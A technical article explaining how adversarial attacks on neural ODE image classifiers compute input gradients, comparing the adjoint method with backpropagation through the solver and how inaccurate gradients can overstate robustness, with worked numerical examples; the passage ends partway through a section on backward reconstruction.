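# Adjoint gradients and backpropagation through the solver in adversarial attacks on neural ODEs

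## Neural ODE classifiers and the gradient an attack needs

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a neural network layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The layer's input becomes the starting state z(0), a small neural network f gives the rate of change of that state at every moment, and the output is the state at a fixed end time T:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z(t), t), \qquad z(0) = \text{layer input}, \qquad \text{layer output} = z(T).$$

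*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova et al., 2018) introduced the neural ODE layer, and other researchers soon built image classifiers around it. Like other image classifiers, these have adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies them. Attackers usually find them by following the input gradient, the derivative of the attack's loss with respect to the model's input. For most networks, the same backpropagation used in training computes this gradient. For a neural ODE, there is more than one way to compute it, the results can differ, and an inaccurate gradient can make the model look harder to fool than it is.

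### From a residual block to a solver

The neural ODE grew out of the residual network, or ResNet, a deep network in which each block adds a correction to its own input: $z_{n+1} = z_n + f(z_n)$. Euler's method, the simplest recipe for following a differential equation, has almost the same form. It moves the state along its current slope for a short time h:

$$z_{n+1} = z_n + h\, f(z_n, t_n).$$

The two formulas are the same when h = 1, so a residual block is one Euler step of size 1. As the steps shrink and their number grows, the limit is the differential equation at the start of this section. The ODE classifier uses the same f from 0 to T, while a ResNet has separate weights in every block, so the ODE classifier needs fewer parameters. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues' ODE classifier had 0.22 million parameters and a test error of 0.42%, compared with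 0.60 million and 0.41% for the matching ResNet.

When f is a neural network, nobody can write z(T) down in closed form. A program called a solver approximates it by taking finite steps. Euler's method uses only the slope at the start of each step. Heun's method, a simple member of the Runge–Kutta family, makes a trial Euler step, evaluates the slope where that step lands, and then moves along the average of the two slopes:

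$$z_{n+1} = z_n + \tfrac{h}{2}\Big( f(z_n, t_n) + f\big(z_n + h f(z_n, t_n),\, t_{n+1}\big) \Big).$$

The second evaluation of f improves accuracy. Numerical analysts rank methods by their order r, where halving the step divides the error at time T by roughly $2^r$. *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020) gives the orders as 1 for Euler, 2 for the midpoint method (a relative of Heun's) and 4 for the classic four-evaluation Runge–Kutta method, RK4. Whatever the method, the solver computes its output through a finite chain of evaluations of f, so it can be written out as an ordinary deep network that reuses its weights.

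Some solvers take steps of a fixed size, while an adaptive solver chooses each step from an estimate of its own error. DOPRI5, a common choice, computes a fourth-order and a fifth-order estimate of the next state. As Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues describe in *Defending Neural ODE Image Classifiers from Adversarial Attacks with Tolerance Randomization*, the solver discards the step and tries a smaller one if the two estimates differ by more than a preset tolerance, and lengthens the step if they agree more closely than necessary. The number of steps therefore varies with the image and the tolerance. Chen and colleagues, who trained with tolerance as a tunable setting in mind, remarked that changing it "changes the behavior of the network", which matters for attacks.

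In an image classifier the ODE layer sits in the middle. Ordinary layers come first and turn the image into a state of suitable size, and ordinary layers come last and turn z(T) into one score per class. Chen and colleagues kept a small ResNet's two downsampling stages and put an ODE layer in place of its six residual blocks. Carrara and colleagues went further and left only one convolutional layer in front, so that the ODE does all the feature extraction, with average pooling and a single fully connected layer behind it. Either way the classifier is a composition,

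$$g(x) = d\big(\Phi(u(x))\big),$$

where u stands for the upstream layers, d for the downstream layers, and Φ for the solver's map from z(0) to its approximation of z(T).

### The attacker and the standard attacks

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises evaluators to assume a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the defence, because a defender cannot count on keeping an algorithm secret. For a neural ODE, that knowledge must include the solver, its step rule and its tolerance as well as the weights. Carrara and colleagues draw the tolerance at random for each prediction and flag an image as suspicious when the predictions disagree, but they test this scheme against an attacker who does not know about it. Carlini and colleagues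 see no justification for studying that kind of attacker, though they allow a defender some fresh randomness at test time if the attacker knows its distribution.

The attacker's power is a bound on the size of the change. For an image x with correct label y, an attack succeeds if it finds an x′ such that

$$\arg\max_k\, g_k(x') \neq y, \qquad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^d.$$

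When p = ∞, no pixel value may change by more than ε. The usual budget is ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The bound is a rough approximation of "looks the same to a person". Carlini and colleagues concede that it matches real threats poorly, but defend it because it makes claims testable and because a model that fails under this bound will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

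The workhorse is projected gradient descent, PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard. It starts at the image or at a random point near it and repeats

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big( x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(g(x^{(k)}), y)\big) \Big).$$

Here L is the loss that the attacker wants to raise, α is the step size, and Π is the projection back into the allowed region, which clips each pixel when p = ∞. Taking a single step of size ε gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack.

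Because of the sign function in this formula, PGD in the ∞-norm discards the size of every gradient coordinate. A gradient that is ten times too large, or that has each coordinate shrunk by its own positive factor, produces exactly the same attack as the correct one. But a tiny numerical error can flip the sign of a coordinate whose true value is close to zero, and the pixel then moves the full distance α the wrong way. The relative error of a gradient, which numerical analysts normally report, is therefore an imperfect guide to how much it harms the attack. The harm depends on how many signs are wrong and whether those coordinates matter to the loss. Attacks in the 2-norm keep the proportions between coordinates, so scaling coordinates by different factors changes the attack.

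Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients. They had restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. Their networks were conventional, so backpropagation returned the gradient of the function under attack. For a neural ODE, we need to check whether the computed gradient is also the gradient of that function.

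Croce and Hein (2020) assembled AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* as a minimum test for new defences. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of APGD, a PGD that starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the class scores. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square Attack changes the image at random, keeps the changes that help, and uses no gradient. Across 49 deterministic models from published defences, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in every case but one, and in 13 cases the gap exceeded ten percentage points. Three of the four attacks depend on the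 input gradient, so a poor gradient through a neural ODE weakens most of the ensemble.

### Why a poor gradient flatters the model

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. An attack that succeeds on an image has found a perturbation that works, but an attack that fails may have missed one. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation, as Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. A defective gradient can make a model look more robust than it is, but not less, as long as the attacker runs each candidate perturbation through the model itself.

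Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients mislead an attack searching for them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference, found that seven relied on gradient masking, and broke six of those completely and the seventh partially. The paper calls missing or incorrect gradients "shattered" and lists numerical instability, including the unintended kind, among their causes. An ODE solver could plausibly introduce such instability. Croce and Hein's results show how large the effect of gradient masking can be. One CIFAR-10 defence kept its full clean accuracy of 79.28% under the FAB attack, but Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

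Athalye and colleagues also list five symptoms of masking, among them black-box attacks that beat white-box ones and success rates that do not rise with the budget. These are useful warnings, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to treating the list as a sufficient test, since some cases of masking do not show the symptoms.

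Researchers claimed early on that neural ODEs naturally resist adversarial attacks. *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2019) found ODE classifiers more accurate under attack than convolutional networks of the same size. *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Chu, Wei and Zhao, 2020) reported that neural ODEs with no special training outperformed even networks trained on adversarial examples.

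Some of these figures must be far from the true robust accuracy. Chu and colleagues report 75.23% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with ε = 0.5. If pixels run from 0 to 1, as they state for another of their MNIST attacks, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every test image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives that image one label, so its worst-case accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%. The gradient may not be the only reason the attack fell short, since its 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4 from its starting point. The reported accuracy therefore reflects a weak attack and is almost no evidence that the model is robust.

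Similar claims still appear, with more careful checks for gradient masking. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) uses regularisation to encourage contracting dynamics, in which neighbouring trajectories move closer together over time. On MNIST, accuracy was 64.9% under a direct PGD attack of size 0.03 and 89.3% on adversarial examples transferred from an unregularised neural ODE. The paper concludes that its method does not mask gradients. The comparison rules out the crudest form of masking, in which transferred examples are more effective than the direct attack, but a better gradient might still have reduced accuracy below 64.9%.

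### The deployed model is the target

An adversarial attack on a neural ODE classifier should use the gradient of the function the deployed model computes at test time, including the solver, its step rule and its tolerance. An adversarial example has to change the output that somebody receives, and that output comes from the solver's discrete result, not from the exact solution of the differential equation on which the model's theory is based.

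The difference between the solver's output and the exact ODE solution is sometimes negligible, depending on the step size used in training. *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (Ott, Hennig and colleagues, 2020) trained neural ODEs with one step size and evaluated them with another solver of equal or smaller numerical error. Below a critical training step size, which varied by dataset, the choice of test solver made no clear difference. Above it, test accuracy dropped sharply when the test solver was more precise. Training adjusts the weights to make the numerical result correct, so with coarse steps f comes to depend on the solver's errors. The numerical trajectories of such a model even cross, which the solutions of a well-behaved ODE cannot do. This also weakens the theoretical case for robustness, since Yan and colleagues explained their results by the fact that trajectories do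 not cross.

Below the critical step size, the reply is stronger but still incomplete. Ott and colleagues attribute the agreement between solvers to a margin, meaning that the downstream classifier gives the same label as long as z(T) moves by less than some threshold. Clean images mostly have such a margin, but an attack works by removing it, and at the decision boundary even a small discrepancy between two solvers can change the label. Agreement on clean accuracy is therefore weak evidence of agreement on adversarial inputs.

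A one-dimensional example shows that the gradient of the exact solution and the gradient through the solver can have opposite signs. Take f(z) = −3z and T = 1. The exact solution is z(1) = e⁻³·z(0), about 0.05·z(0), so the output rises slightly when the input rises. One Euler step of size 1 gives z(0) − 3z(0) = −2z(0), so the output falls when the input rises. An attacker who uses the exact derivative against this one-step model gets the sign wrong, and PGD uses only the sign. Ten Euler steps of size 0.1 give a factor of 0.7¹⁰, about 0.028, which is little more than half the exact value but has the same sign, so PGD would take the same step with either.

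An attacker must test adversarial examples on the deployed model but can choose the search direction by any method. Athalye and colleagues used this freedom in Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the defence unchanged in the forward pass and replaces the layer that obstructs the gradient with a differentiable approximation in the backward pass only. When they made the replacement in both passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely. An attacker therefore does not have to use the gradient method with which the defender trained the model. An adjoint gradient is also legitimate, and an adversarial example found with it counts in full if it fools the deployed model.

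It still makes sense to start from the deployed model's own gradient, because where that gradient exists and is nonzero, a small enough step along it is certain to raise the model's loss, which a different function's gradient doesn't guarantee. But the guarantee is only local, and a loss surface can be so rough that its exact gradient is useless beyond a tiny distance. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA can help even on networks that are already differentiable.

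In practice many attackers never make the choice. An attack library asks the model for its input gradient and receives whatever the model's code returns, which is usually whatever the defender set up for training. By the chain rule that gradient is a product,

$$\nabla_x L = J_u^{\top}\, J_\Phi^{\top}\, \nabla_{z(T)} L,$$

where $J_u$ and $J_\Phi$ are the matrices of partial derivatives of the upstream layers and of the solver's map. Backpropagation supplies the two outer factors exactly as in any other network. The middle factor is where the methods part: the code may apply the chain rule to the solver's own steps, or it may solve a second, "adjoint" differential equation backwards in time.

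## Two ways to compute the input gradient

Both methods compute $J_\Phi^{\top}\nabla_{z(T)}L$, the gradient of the loss with respect to z(0). Numerical analysts call the adjoint route optimize-then-discretize because it derives the gradient from the differential equation before a solver discretizes time. They call the chain-rule route discretize-then-optimize. The names come from training but also fit attacks, which optimize the pixels instead of the weights.

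### The adjoint equation

Let a(t) be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the state z(t). It measures how much L would change if z(t) were perturbed slightly and the differential equation were then solved from the perturbed state to time T. Backpropagation through the downstream layers gives a(T), the gradient with respect to the layer's output. The attacker wants a(0), the gradient with respect to the layer's input, and so needs a rule for computing it from a(T).

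Chen and colleagues derive the rule by applying the chain rule to a very short stretch of time. Over a time ε the state moves to

$$z(t+\varepsilon) = z(t) + \varepsilon f(z(t),t) + O(\varepsilon^2),$$

so the matrix of derivatives of the later state with respect to the earlier one is $I + \varepsilon J(t) + O(\varepsilon^2)$, where J(t) is the Jacobian ∂f/∂z at z(t). The chain rule gives

$$a(t)^{\top} = a(t+\varepsilon)^{\top}\big(I + \varepsilon J(t) + O(\varepsilon^2)\big).$$

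Subtracting $a(t+\varepsilon)^{\top}$ from both sides, dividing by −ε and letting ε shrink to zero leaves the adjoint equation:

$$\frac{da(t)^{\top}}{dt} = -\,a(t)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z}(z(t),t), \qquad a(T) = \nabla_{z(T)}L.$$

Solving the adjoint ODE backwards from $T$ to 0 gives $a(0) = a(T) + \int_0^T J(t)^{\top}a(t)\,dt$. If the model has no layers before the ODE, $a(0)$ is the input gradient. Otherwise, the input gradient is $J_u^{\top}a(0)$, where $J_u$ is the Jacobian of those layers.

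A different argument leads to the same result. Suppose the attacker perturbs z(0) by a small vector δ(0). To first order the perturbation evolves as dδ/dt = J(t)δ, and its inner product with a(t) never changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(a^{\top}\delta\big) = -a^{\top}J\delta + a^{\top}J\delta = 0.$$

So $a(0)^{\top}\delta(0) = a(T)^{\top}\delta(T)$, and the right-hand side is the first-order change in the loss. Since this holds for every δ(0), a(0) is the gradient with respect to z(0). *Symplectic Runge-Kutta schemes for adjoint equations, automatic differentiation, optimal control and more* (Sanz-Serna, 2015) bases its account of numerical gradients on this conserved product. A backward recursion returns the exact derivative of the solver's output if it conserves the product at every step, but generally not otherwise.

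An attacker could also integrate δ forwards, but that takes one solve per input coordinate, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The adjoint equation needs one backward solve regardless of the number of coordinates. Automatic differentiation computes the product $a^{\top}J$ without building the Jacobian $J$, using about as much computation as one evaluation of f.

The adjoint equation's sign convention varies between sources, so it should be checked before use. *A note on the adjoint method for neural ordinary differential equation network* (Hu, 2024) treats a(t) as a Lagrange multiplier and starts it from minus the gradient of the loss. Its a(0) is therefore minus the input gradient, and a PGD attack that used it unchanged would lower the loss at every step. Hu also derives the gradient for training, where z(0) is fixed and the weights are perturbed, so the boundary term at time 0 drops out. In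 an attack, the weights are fixed and z(0) is perturbed, so that boundary term gives the whole input gradient.

The adjoint equation contains J(t), which depends on the state z(t), so solving it backwards requires the forward trajectory in some form.

### The chain rule through the solver's steps

Backpropagation through the solver starts from the numbers that the solver produced. Write $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_N$ for its successive states and $\lambda_n$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $z_n$. The Jacobian of an Euler step is $I + hJ(z_n,t_n)$, so the chain rule reads

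$$\lambda_N = \nabla_{z_N}L, \qquad \lambda_n = \lambda_{n+1} + h\,J(z_n,t_n)^{\top}\lambda_{n+1}.$$

Apart from rounding, $\lambda_0$ is the exact derivative of the function that the solver computed, even if the solver is crude. *Differentiating through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026) states more generally that the discretize-first route gives the exact gradient of the discrete objective at any step size, while the calculus-first route gives an approximation that becomes exact only as the step size goes to zero.

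Runge–Kutta methods need a little more bookkeeping because each step has several stages. An explicit method with s stages computes, for i = 1 to s,

$$Z_i = z_n + h\sum_{j<i}\alpha_{ij}k_j, \qquad k_i = f(Z_i,\, t_n + c_i h),$$

and then sets $z_{n+1} = z_n + h\sum_i b_i k_i$. The coefficients α, b and c define the method. Each slope $k_i$ affects the loss directly through the final sum and indirectly through every later stage. If $\kappa_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $k_i$, and $J_i$ is the Jacobian of f at $Z_i$, the reverse pass runs from the last stage to the first:

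$$\kappa_i = h\,b_i\,\lambda_{n+1} + h\sum_{j>i}\alpha_{ji}\,J_j^{\top}\kappa_j, \qquad \lambda_n = \lambda_{n+1} + \sum_{i=1}^{s}J_i^{\top}\kappa_i.$$

*A C++ implementation of the discrete adjoint sensitivity analysis method* (2024) implements this kind of reverse pass by hand for a general explicit method and uses automatic differentiation only for the products with $J_i$. In PyTorch or JAX, users don't have to write this pass because the framework records the stages and backpropagates through them.

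For Heun's method, with trial point $z^* = z_n + h f(z_n)$, the formulas reduce to

$$\lambda_n = \lambda_{n+1} + \tfrac{h}{2}J(z^*)^{\top}\lambda_{n+1} + \tfrac{h}{2}J(z_n)^{\top}\big(\lambda_{n+1} + h\,J(z^*)^{\top}\lambda_{n+1}\big).$$

The Jacobians are taken at the two points where the forward pass evaluated f. One of these is the trial point, which the solver computes and then discards.

### Three procedures and what they cost

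In practice attackers meet three procedures, because a program can supply the adjoint equation with its trajectory in two ways.

Backpropagation through the solver stores the state and the activations inside f at every stage, since the chain rule needs them. Memory grows with the number of evaluations times the size of f. DOPRI5 makes six evaluations per step, so a solve with 20 steps takes as much memory as a network of 120 copies of f.

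The adjoint method with stored states keeps only the solver's states, about 20 in the same example, and reads z(t) from them while solving the adjoint equation backwards in time. The backward solver has to interpolate between the stored states if it chooses its own steps or has stages in the middle of a step.

The adjoint method with backward reconstruction stores only the final state z(T). It then integrates z and the adjoint a together from T back to 0, recomputing the trajectory along the way. Chen and colleagues proposed this version, and it is why neural ODEs are known for constant memory use. The recomputed trajectory may not return to z(0), because Runge–Kutta methods are not time-reversible in general, as *Symplectic Adjoint Method for Exact Gradient of Neural ODE with Minimal Memory* (2021) points out.

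| Procedure | Kept from the forward pass | Work in the backward pass | Function it differentiates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation through the solver | States and activations of f for every evaluation | One vector–Jacobian product per forward evaluation | The solver's own map, exactly |
| Adjoint, stored or interpolated states | One state per step | As many evaluations as the backward solver takes, each with one call of f and one vector–Jacobian product | The exact ODE solution, approximately, along the solver's trajectory |
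| Adjoint, backward reconstruction | z(T) only | As for stored states, with z integrated as well | The exact ODE solution, approximately, along a recomputed trajectory |

The two versions of the adjoint method can therefore go wrong in two ways. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a survey of differentiable simulation, distinguishes the mismatch between the continuous adjoint and the solver's chain rule from the instability of recomputing the trajectory backwards. Checkpointing, which stores some states and recomputes the rest from them, addresses only the instability. Removing the mismatch requires differentiating the discrete scheme or pairing the forward scheme with a matching adjoint scheme.

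The adjoint method is known for low memory use and speed, but its reputation for speed rests partly on an error. Early versions of Chen and colleagues' paper reported that the backward pass needed about half as many evaluations as the forward pass. In 2026 a replication team traced this figure to a logging bug in the experiment, and the corrected paper gives a median ratio of about 0.8 on the MNIST classifier for tolerances between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹. Chen and colleagues still infer that the adjoint method can take slightly less compute than backpropagation through the solver. But each backward evaluation in the adjoint method calls f and then computes a vector–Jacobian product, whereas backpropagation through the solver uses stored activations and computes only the product. If each operation takes one unit of compute and the forward pass makes 100 evaluations, backpropagation through the solver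 takes about 200 units in total, and the adjoint method, at a ratio of 0.8, takes about 260.

Memory limits can reverse that ranking. *Discretize-Optimize vs. Optimize-Discretize for Time-Series Regression and Continuous Normalizing Flows* (Onken and Ruthotto, 2020) compares both routes for training generative models built on neural ODEs. Backpropagation through the solver was faster at equal batch size, but its stored activations forced much smaller batches. As a result, the adjoint route trained faster on one of five public datasets, taking 186,000 seconds against 281,000, although the two runs also used different solvers. The same trade-off applies to an attack on thousands of test images, since a robustness evaluation repeats the forward and backward pass for every PGD step and every restart.

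Which procedure an attack uses often depends on one argument in the code. In torchdiffeq, the PyTorch package from Chen and colleagues, `odeint_adjoint` uses the adjoint method with reconstruction, and plain `odeint` lets the framework backpropagate through the steps. Diffrax, a similar library for JAX, offers both routes. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025), which uses Diffrax for robot simulation, says a potential drawback of the chain-rule route is that it differentiates the discretized dynamics and not the true continuous ones. This may well be a drawback for a physicist, because the differential equation describes the real object and the solver only approximates it. But it is an advantage for an attacker, because the target is the deployed model.

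### Euler's method on the adjoint equation

Suppose the attacker solves the adjoint equation with the solver's own method, on the solver's own time grid, with every state stored. It would be natural to expect the two gradients to coincide, but in general they do not. An Euler step on the adjoint equation runs backwards from $t_{n+1}$ to $t_n$. Like any Euler step, it uses the slope at the point where it starts, which here is the later time:

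$$a_n = a_{n+1} + h\,J(z_{n+1},t_{n+1})^{\top}a_{n+1}.$$

The adjoint evaluates the Jacobian at the step's output, while the solver's chain rule evaluates it at the step's input, as $J(z_n,t_n)$. Onken and Ruthotto compare the two recursions and find that this index shift is the only difference. *Zero-Shot Size Transfer for Neural ODEs on Sparse Random Graphs* (2026) also works out both methods on a common Euler grid, and reports that the adjoint saves storage but gives gradients that depend on the chosen time discretization.

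The shift makes no difference when the Jacobian is constant. For the linear equation f(z) = −3z from the previous section, one Euler step on the adjoint equation gives 1 − 3 = −2, which equals the solver's gradient. The wrong sign in that example came from using the exact solution's derivative. The shift matters for a neural network because its Jacobian changes along the trajectory.

Better solvers narrow the gap without closing it. Applying Heun's method to the adjoint equation, with stored states on the same grid, gives

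$$a_n = a_{n+1} + \tfrac{h}{2}J(z_{n+1})^{\top}a_{n+1} + \tfrac{h}{2}J(z_n)^{\top}\big(a_{n+1} + h\,J(z_{n+1})^{\top}a_{n+1}\big).$$

This is the chain rule's formula with the trial point $z^*$ replaced by the step's output $z_{n+1}$. The two points differ by $O(h^2)$, so for smooth dynamics the gap between the gradients shrinks about fourfold when the step halves, compared with about twofold for Euler.

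Sanz-Serna shows that backpropagating through a Runge–Kutta solver amounts to integrating the adjoint equation with a second method, which usually has different coefficients and stability from the solver. The two sets of coefficients coincide only for symplectic methods, and no symplectic Runge–Kutta method is explicit. Euler, Heun, RK4 and DOPRI5 are all explicit, so applying the same solver to the adjoint equation does not, in general, reproduce the backpropagated gradient exactly. DOPRI5 also gives one of its stages zero weight in the final sum, and for such solvers the second method is not a Runge–Kutta method.

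Hu's note gives the simpler rule that the adjoint reproduces backpropagation if and only if it uses the same scheme and the same time points as the forward pass. Using the same time points is good advice, but the Euler recursions above show that the rule is wrong if "same scheme" means calling the same solver on the adjoint equation. Hu's own discrete formulas use the forward step's Jacobians, so they are in effect the chain rule written in adjoint notation.

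### A worked example

A simple example with a changing Jacobian is dz/dt = −z² with z(0) = 0.8 and T = 1. The attacker wants to raise z(T), so L = z(T), a(T) = 1, and the Jacobian is −2z. The exact solution is z(1) = z(0)/(1 + z(0)) ≈ 0.444, and the exact input gradient is dz(1)/dz(0) = 1/(1 + z(0))² = 1/3.24 ≈ 0.309.

Suppose the deployed model takes one Euler step, which maps z to z − z². For an input of 0.8, the output is 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, and the derivative is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. The adjoint step uses the Jacobian at the output, −2 × 0.16 = −0.32, and gives 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. Reconstructing the state does not affect this result, because a single adjoint step uses only the Jacobian at z(T).

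At an input of 0.8, a sign-based attack lowers the input if it uses the solver's gradient and raises it if it uses the adjoint gradient. The attack aims to increase the output, so lowering the input is correct, because inputs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give outputs of 0.21, 0.16 and 0.09. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker using the adjoint gradient moves to 0.9 and nearly halves the output. More iterations do not help, because between 0 and 1 the adjoint gradient is 1 − 2z(1 − z), which is always at least 0.5, while the deployed function decreases for all inputs above 0.5. An evaluator would record a failed attack and count the model as robust at this point.

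With four Euler steps of 0.25, the states are 0.8, 0.64, 0.538, 0.465 and 0.411, and each step of either recursion multiplies the gradient by 1 − 0.5z. The solver's chain rule uses the four states at the steps' inputs:

$$0.6 \times 0.68 \times 0.731 \times 0.767 = 0.229.$$

The stored-state adjoint uses the four states at the steps' outputs:

$$0.68 \times 0.731 \times 0.767 \times 0.794 = 0.303.$$

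The reconstructing adjoint starts from 0.411 and takes Euler steps backwards, through 0.453, 0.505 and 0.569. It would arrive at 0.649 instead of the true input 0.8. Its product is

$$0.794 \times 0.773 \times 0.748 \times 0.716 = 0.329.$$

The table adds a run with ten steps.

| Euler steps | Output z(T) | Solver's gradient | Adjoint, stored states | Adjoint, reconstructed states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
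| 1 | 0.160 | −0.600 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| 4 | 0.411 | 0.229 | 0.303 | 0.329 |
| 10 | 0.432 | 0.280 | 0.304 | 0.317 |
| Exact ODE | 0.444 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.309 |

With four steps, the stored-state adjoint is much closer than the solver's gradient to the exact ODE's derivative. This doesn't help the attacker, because the deployed four-step model has slope 0.229 at this input. Changing the input from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the model's output from 0.386 to 0.432, a slope of 0.23.

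With four or more steps, all the gradients have the same sign, so a sign-based attack on this one-dimensional model would make the same move with any of them. In an image classifier, however, the upstream layers add up contributions from many components of a(0) to get the gradient for one pixel, and the sum can change sign if some components are a third too large and others are accurate.

The two gradients agree more closely with Heun's method, even with a single step. The output is 0.467, the solver's gradient is 0.296, and the stored-state adjoint's gradient is 0.480. The adjoint gradient is more than 60% too large, but its sign is correct.

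### When the two gradients agree

In the −z² example it is possible to say exactly how fast the gap closes. The solver's gradient and the stored-state adjoint are products that share all but one factor. With N steps of size h, their ratio is

$$\frac{\text{adjoint}}{\text{solver's gradient}} = \frac{1 - 2h\,z_N}{1 - 2h\,z_0}.$$

The adjoint is 32% too large with four steps, 9% with ten and about 0.7% with a hundred.

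Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs*, prove a general result of this kind for a simple neural ODE in which f applies an activation function to the state and then multiplies by a weight matrix. If the activation and its derivative are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that neither can change faster than some fixed rate, the gradient of the N-step Euler network differs from the gradient of the continuous model by at most a constant divided by N. The main result covers gradients with respect to the weights, but a supporting lemma bounds the error of the adjoint state at the same rate. The input gradient is a(0) multiplied by a fixed input matrix, so the same rate holds for it too. An accurate numerical solution of the adjoint equation also approaches the continuous gradient, so the two routes agree for small enough steps.

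The theorem holds for randomly initialized weights, and Gao and colleagues extend the analysis to training only for very wide networks, whose weights barely change. They confirmed the 1/N rate on MNIST with 10 to 1,000 Euler steps, but again used random weights, along with the smooth activation Softplus. The constant in the lemma contains an exponential inside another exponential, both growing with T and the scale of the weights, so for a trained model the bound may be too loose to be useful at realistic step counts. The theorem also excludes ReLU, whose derivative jumps from 0 to 1. A neural ODE with ReLU still has a unique solution, as Chen and colleagues note, and its two gradients may well converge in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

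Onken and Ruthotto compared the two methods while training a small neural ODE on a time series. They checked each computed gradient g against the loss F. If g is correct, F(θ) + h·gᵀv predicts F(θ + hv) with an error that shrinks like h², for any direction v. The gradient from backpropagation through a fixed-step RK4 solver passed this test at both training iterations they examined. The adjoint gradient, computed with adaptive DOPRI5 solves, passed at iteration 14 but failed at iteration 24. There, for every h they tried, its prediction was worse than assuming that the loss did not change. For small h, this can happen only if the predicted slope has the wrong sign or is more than twice the true slope. They tested only one direction in a tiny model, and the gradient was for weights, not inputs, but the result shows that a default adjoint setup can fail partway through a run in which it had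 worked.

Tightening the tolerance of the backward solve reduces the error in solving the adjoint equation but leaves the error of the deployed solver unchanged. In the one-step example, even a perfect backward solve returns a positive gradient, while the deployed model's slope at 0.8 is negative. Trajectories of a one-dimensional ODE cannot cross, so the exact output always rises with the input, and the adjoint equation gives a positive gradient along any trajectory. Smaller steps bring the two gradients together only if the deployed model also takes small steps, and the attacker does not control its step size.

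### Leaving out the parameter integral

Training needs the gradient with respect to the weights θ, which the adjoint method obtains from a further integral,

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \int_0^T a(t)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}(z(t),t)\,dt.$$

Library code typically appends the integral for the parameter gradient to the joint system and solves everything in one backward call. An attack holds the weights fixed and needs only a(0), so the attacker can omit this integral because the adjoint equation that determines a(0) does not contain it.

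With an adaptive solver, deleting the parameter integral also avoids rejected steps. Kidger, Chen and Lyons (2021), in *Hey, that's not an ODE*, noticed that the solver includes the parameter channels in its error estimate and rejects steps because of them. The solver divides each channel's estimated error by a scale that grows with the channel's magnitude. The parameter integral starts from zero at time T, so its scale there is tiny, and even a harmless error looks large. A model with d state variables and p parameters has 1 + 2d + p channels that can trigger a rejection. Only the 2d channels of z and a feed back into the dynamics, where an early error can grow.

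Kidger and colleagues gave the parameter channels zero weight in the error norm, which makes it a seminorm, and changed nothing else. Across their experiments, the backward pass needed a median of 40% fewer evaluations, with no loss in the models' performance. On a speech-recognition task, the reduction rose from 40% at the loosest tolerance to 62% at the tightest. For generative models of images, it was between 7% and 14% on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They found that the ratio of parameters to state variables explains only part of this difference. Image classifiers also have large states, so the reduction for an attacker will probably be nearer the lower figures.

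Deleting the weight-gradient integral in an attack has the same effect on the step sizes as using the seminorm. Both remove needless step rejections, which had made the backward solver take smaller steps than its tolerance required for z and a, and so had made a(0) more accurate. Without these rejections, the solver takes longer steps at the same nominal tolerance, and a(0) usually changes slightly. Two attackers who report the same adjoint tolerance may therefore be using different gradients if only one of them kept the weights in the backward solve. With backpropagation through the solver, skipping the weight gradients saves work without altering the input gradient, because the forward pass has already fixed the steps.

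## Why integrating backwards can give a wrong gradient

When f is Lipschitz continuous, as ReLU networks are, only one solution of the differential equation passes through each state, so in theory integrating from z(T) back to time 0 retraces the path to z(0). The adjoint method with backward reconstruction relies on this to save memory. But its backward pass starts from the solver's approximation of z(T) and takes finite steps, which usually do not undo the forward steps.

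### Ten steps forward and ten steps back

Suppose we solve dz/dt = −cz with Euler's method, using a step size h such that hc = 0.5. Each forward step multiplies the state by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so undoing it would mean multiplying by 2. An Euler step backwards in time uses the slope at the state where it starts, so it multiplies by 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 instead. One step forward and one step back give 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the starting state, and ten steps forward and ten back give 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%.

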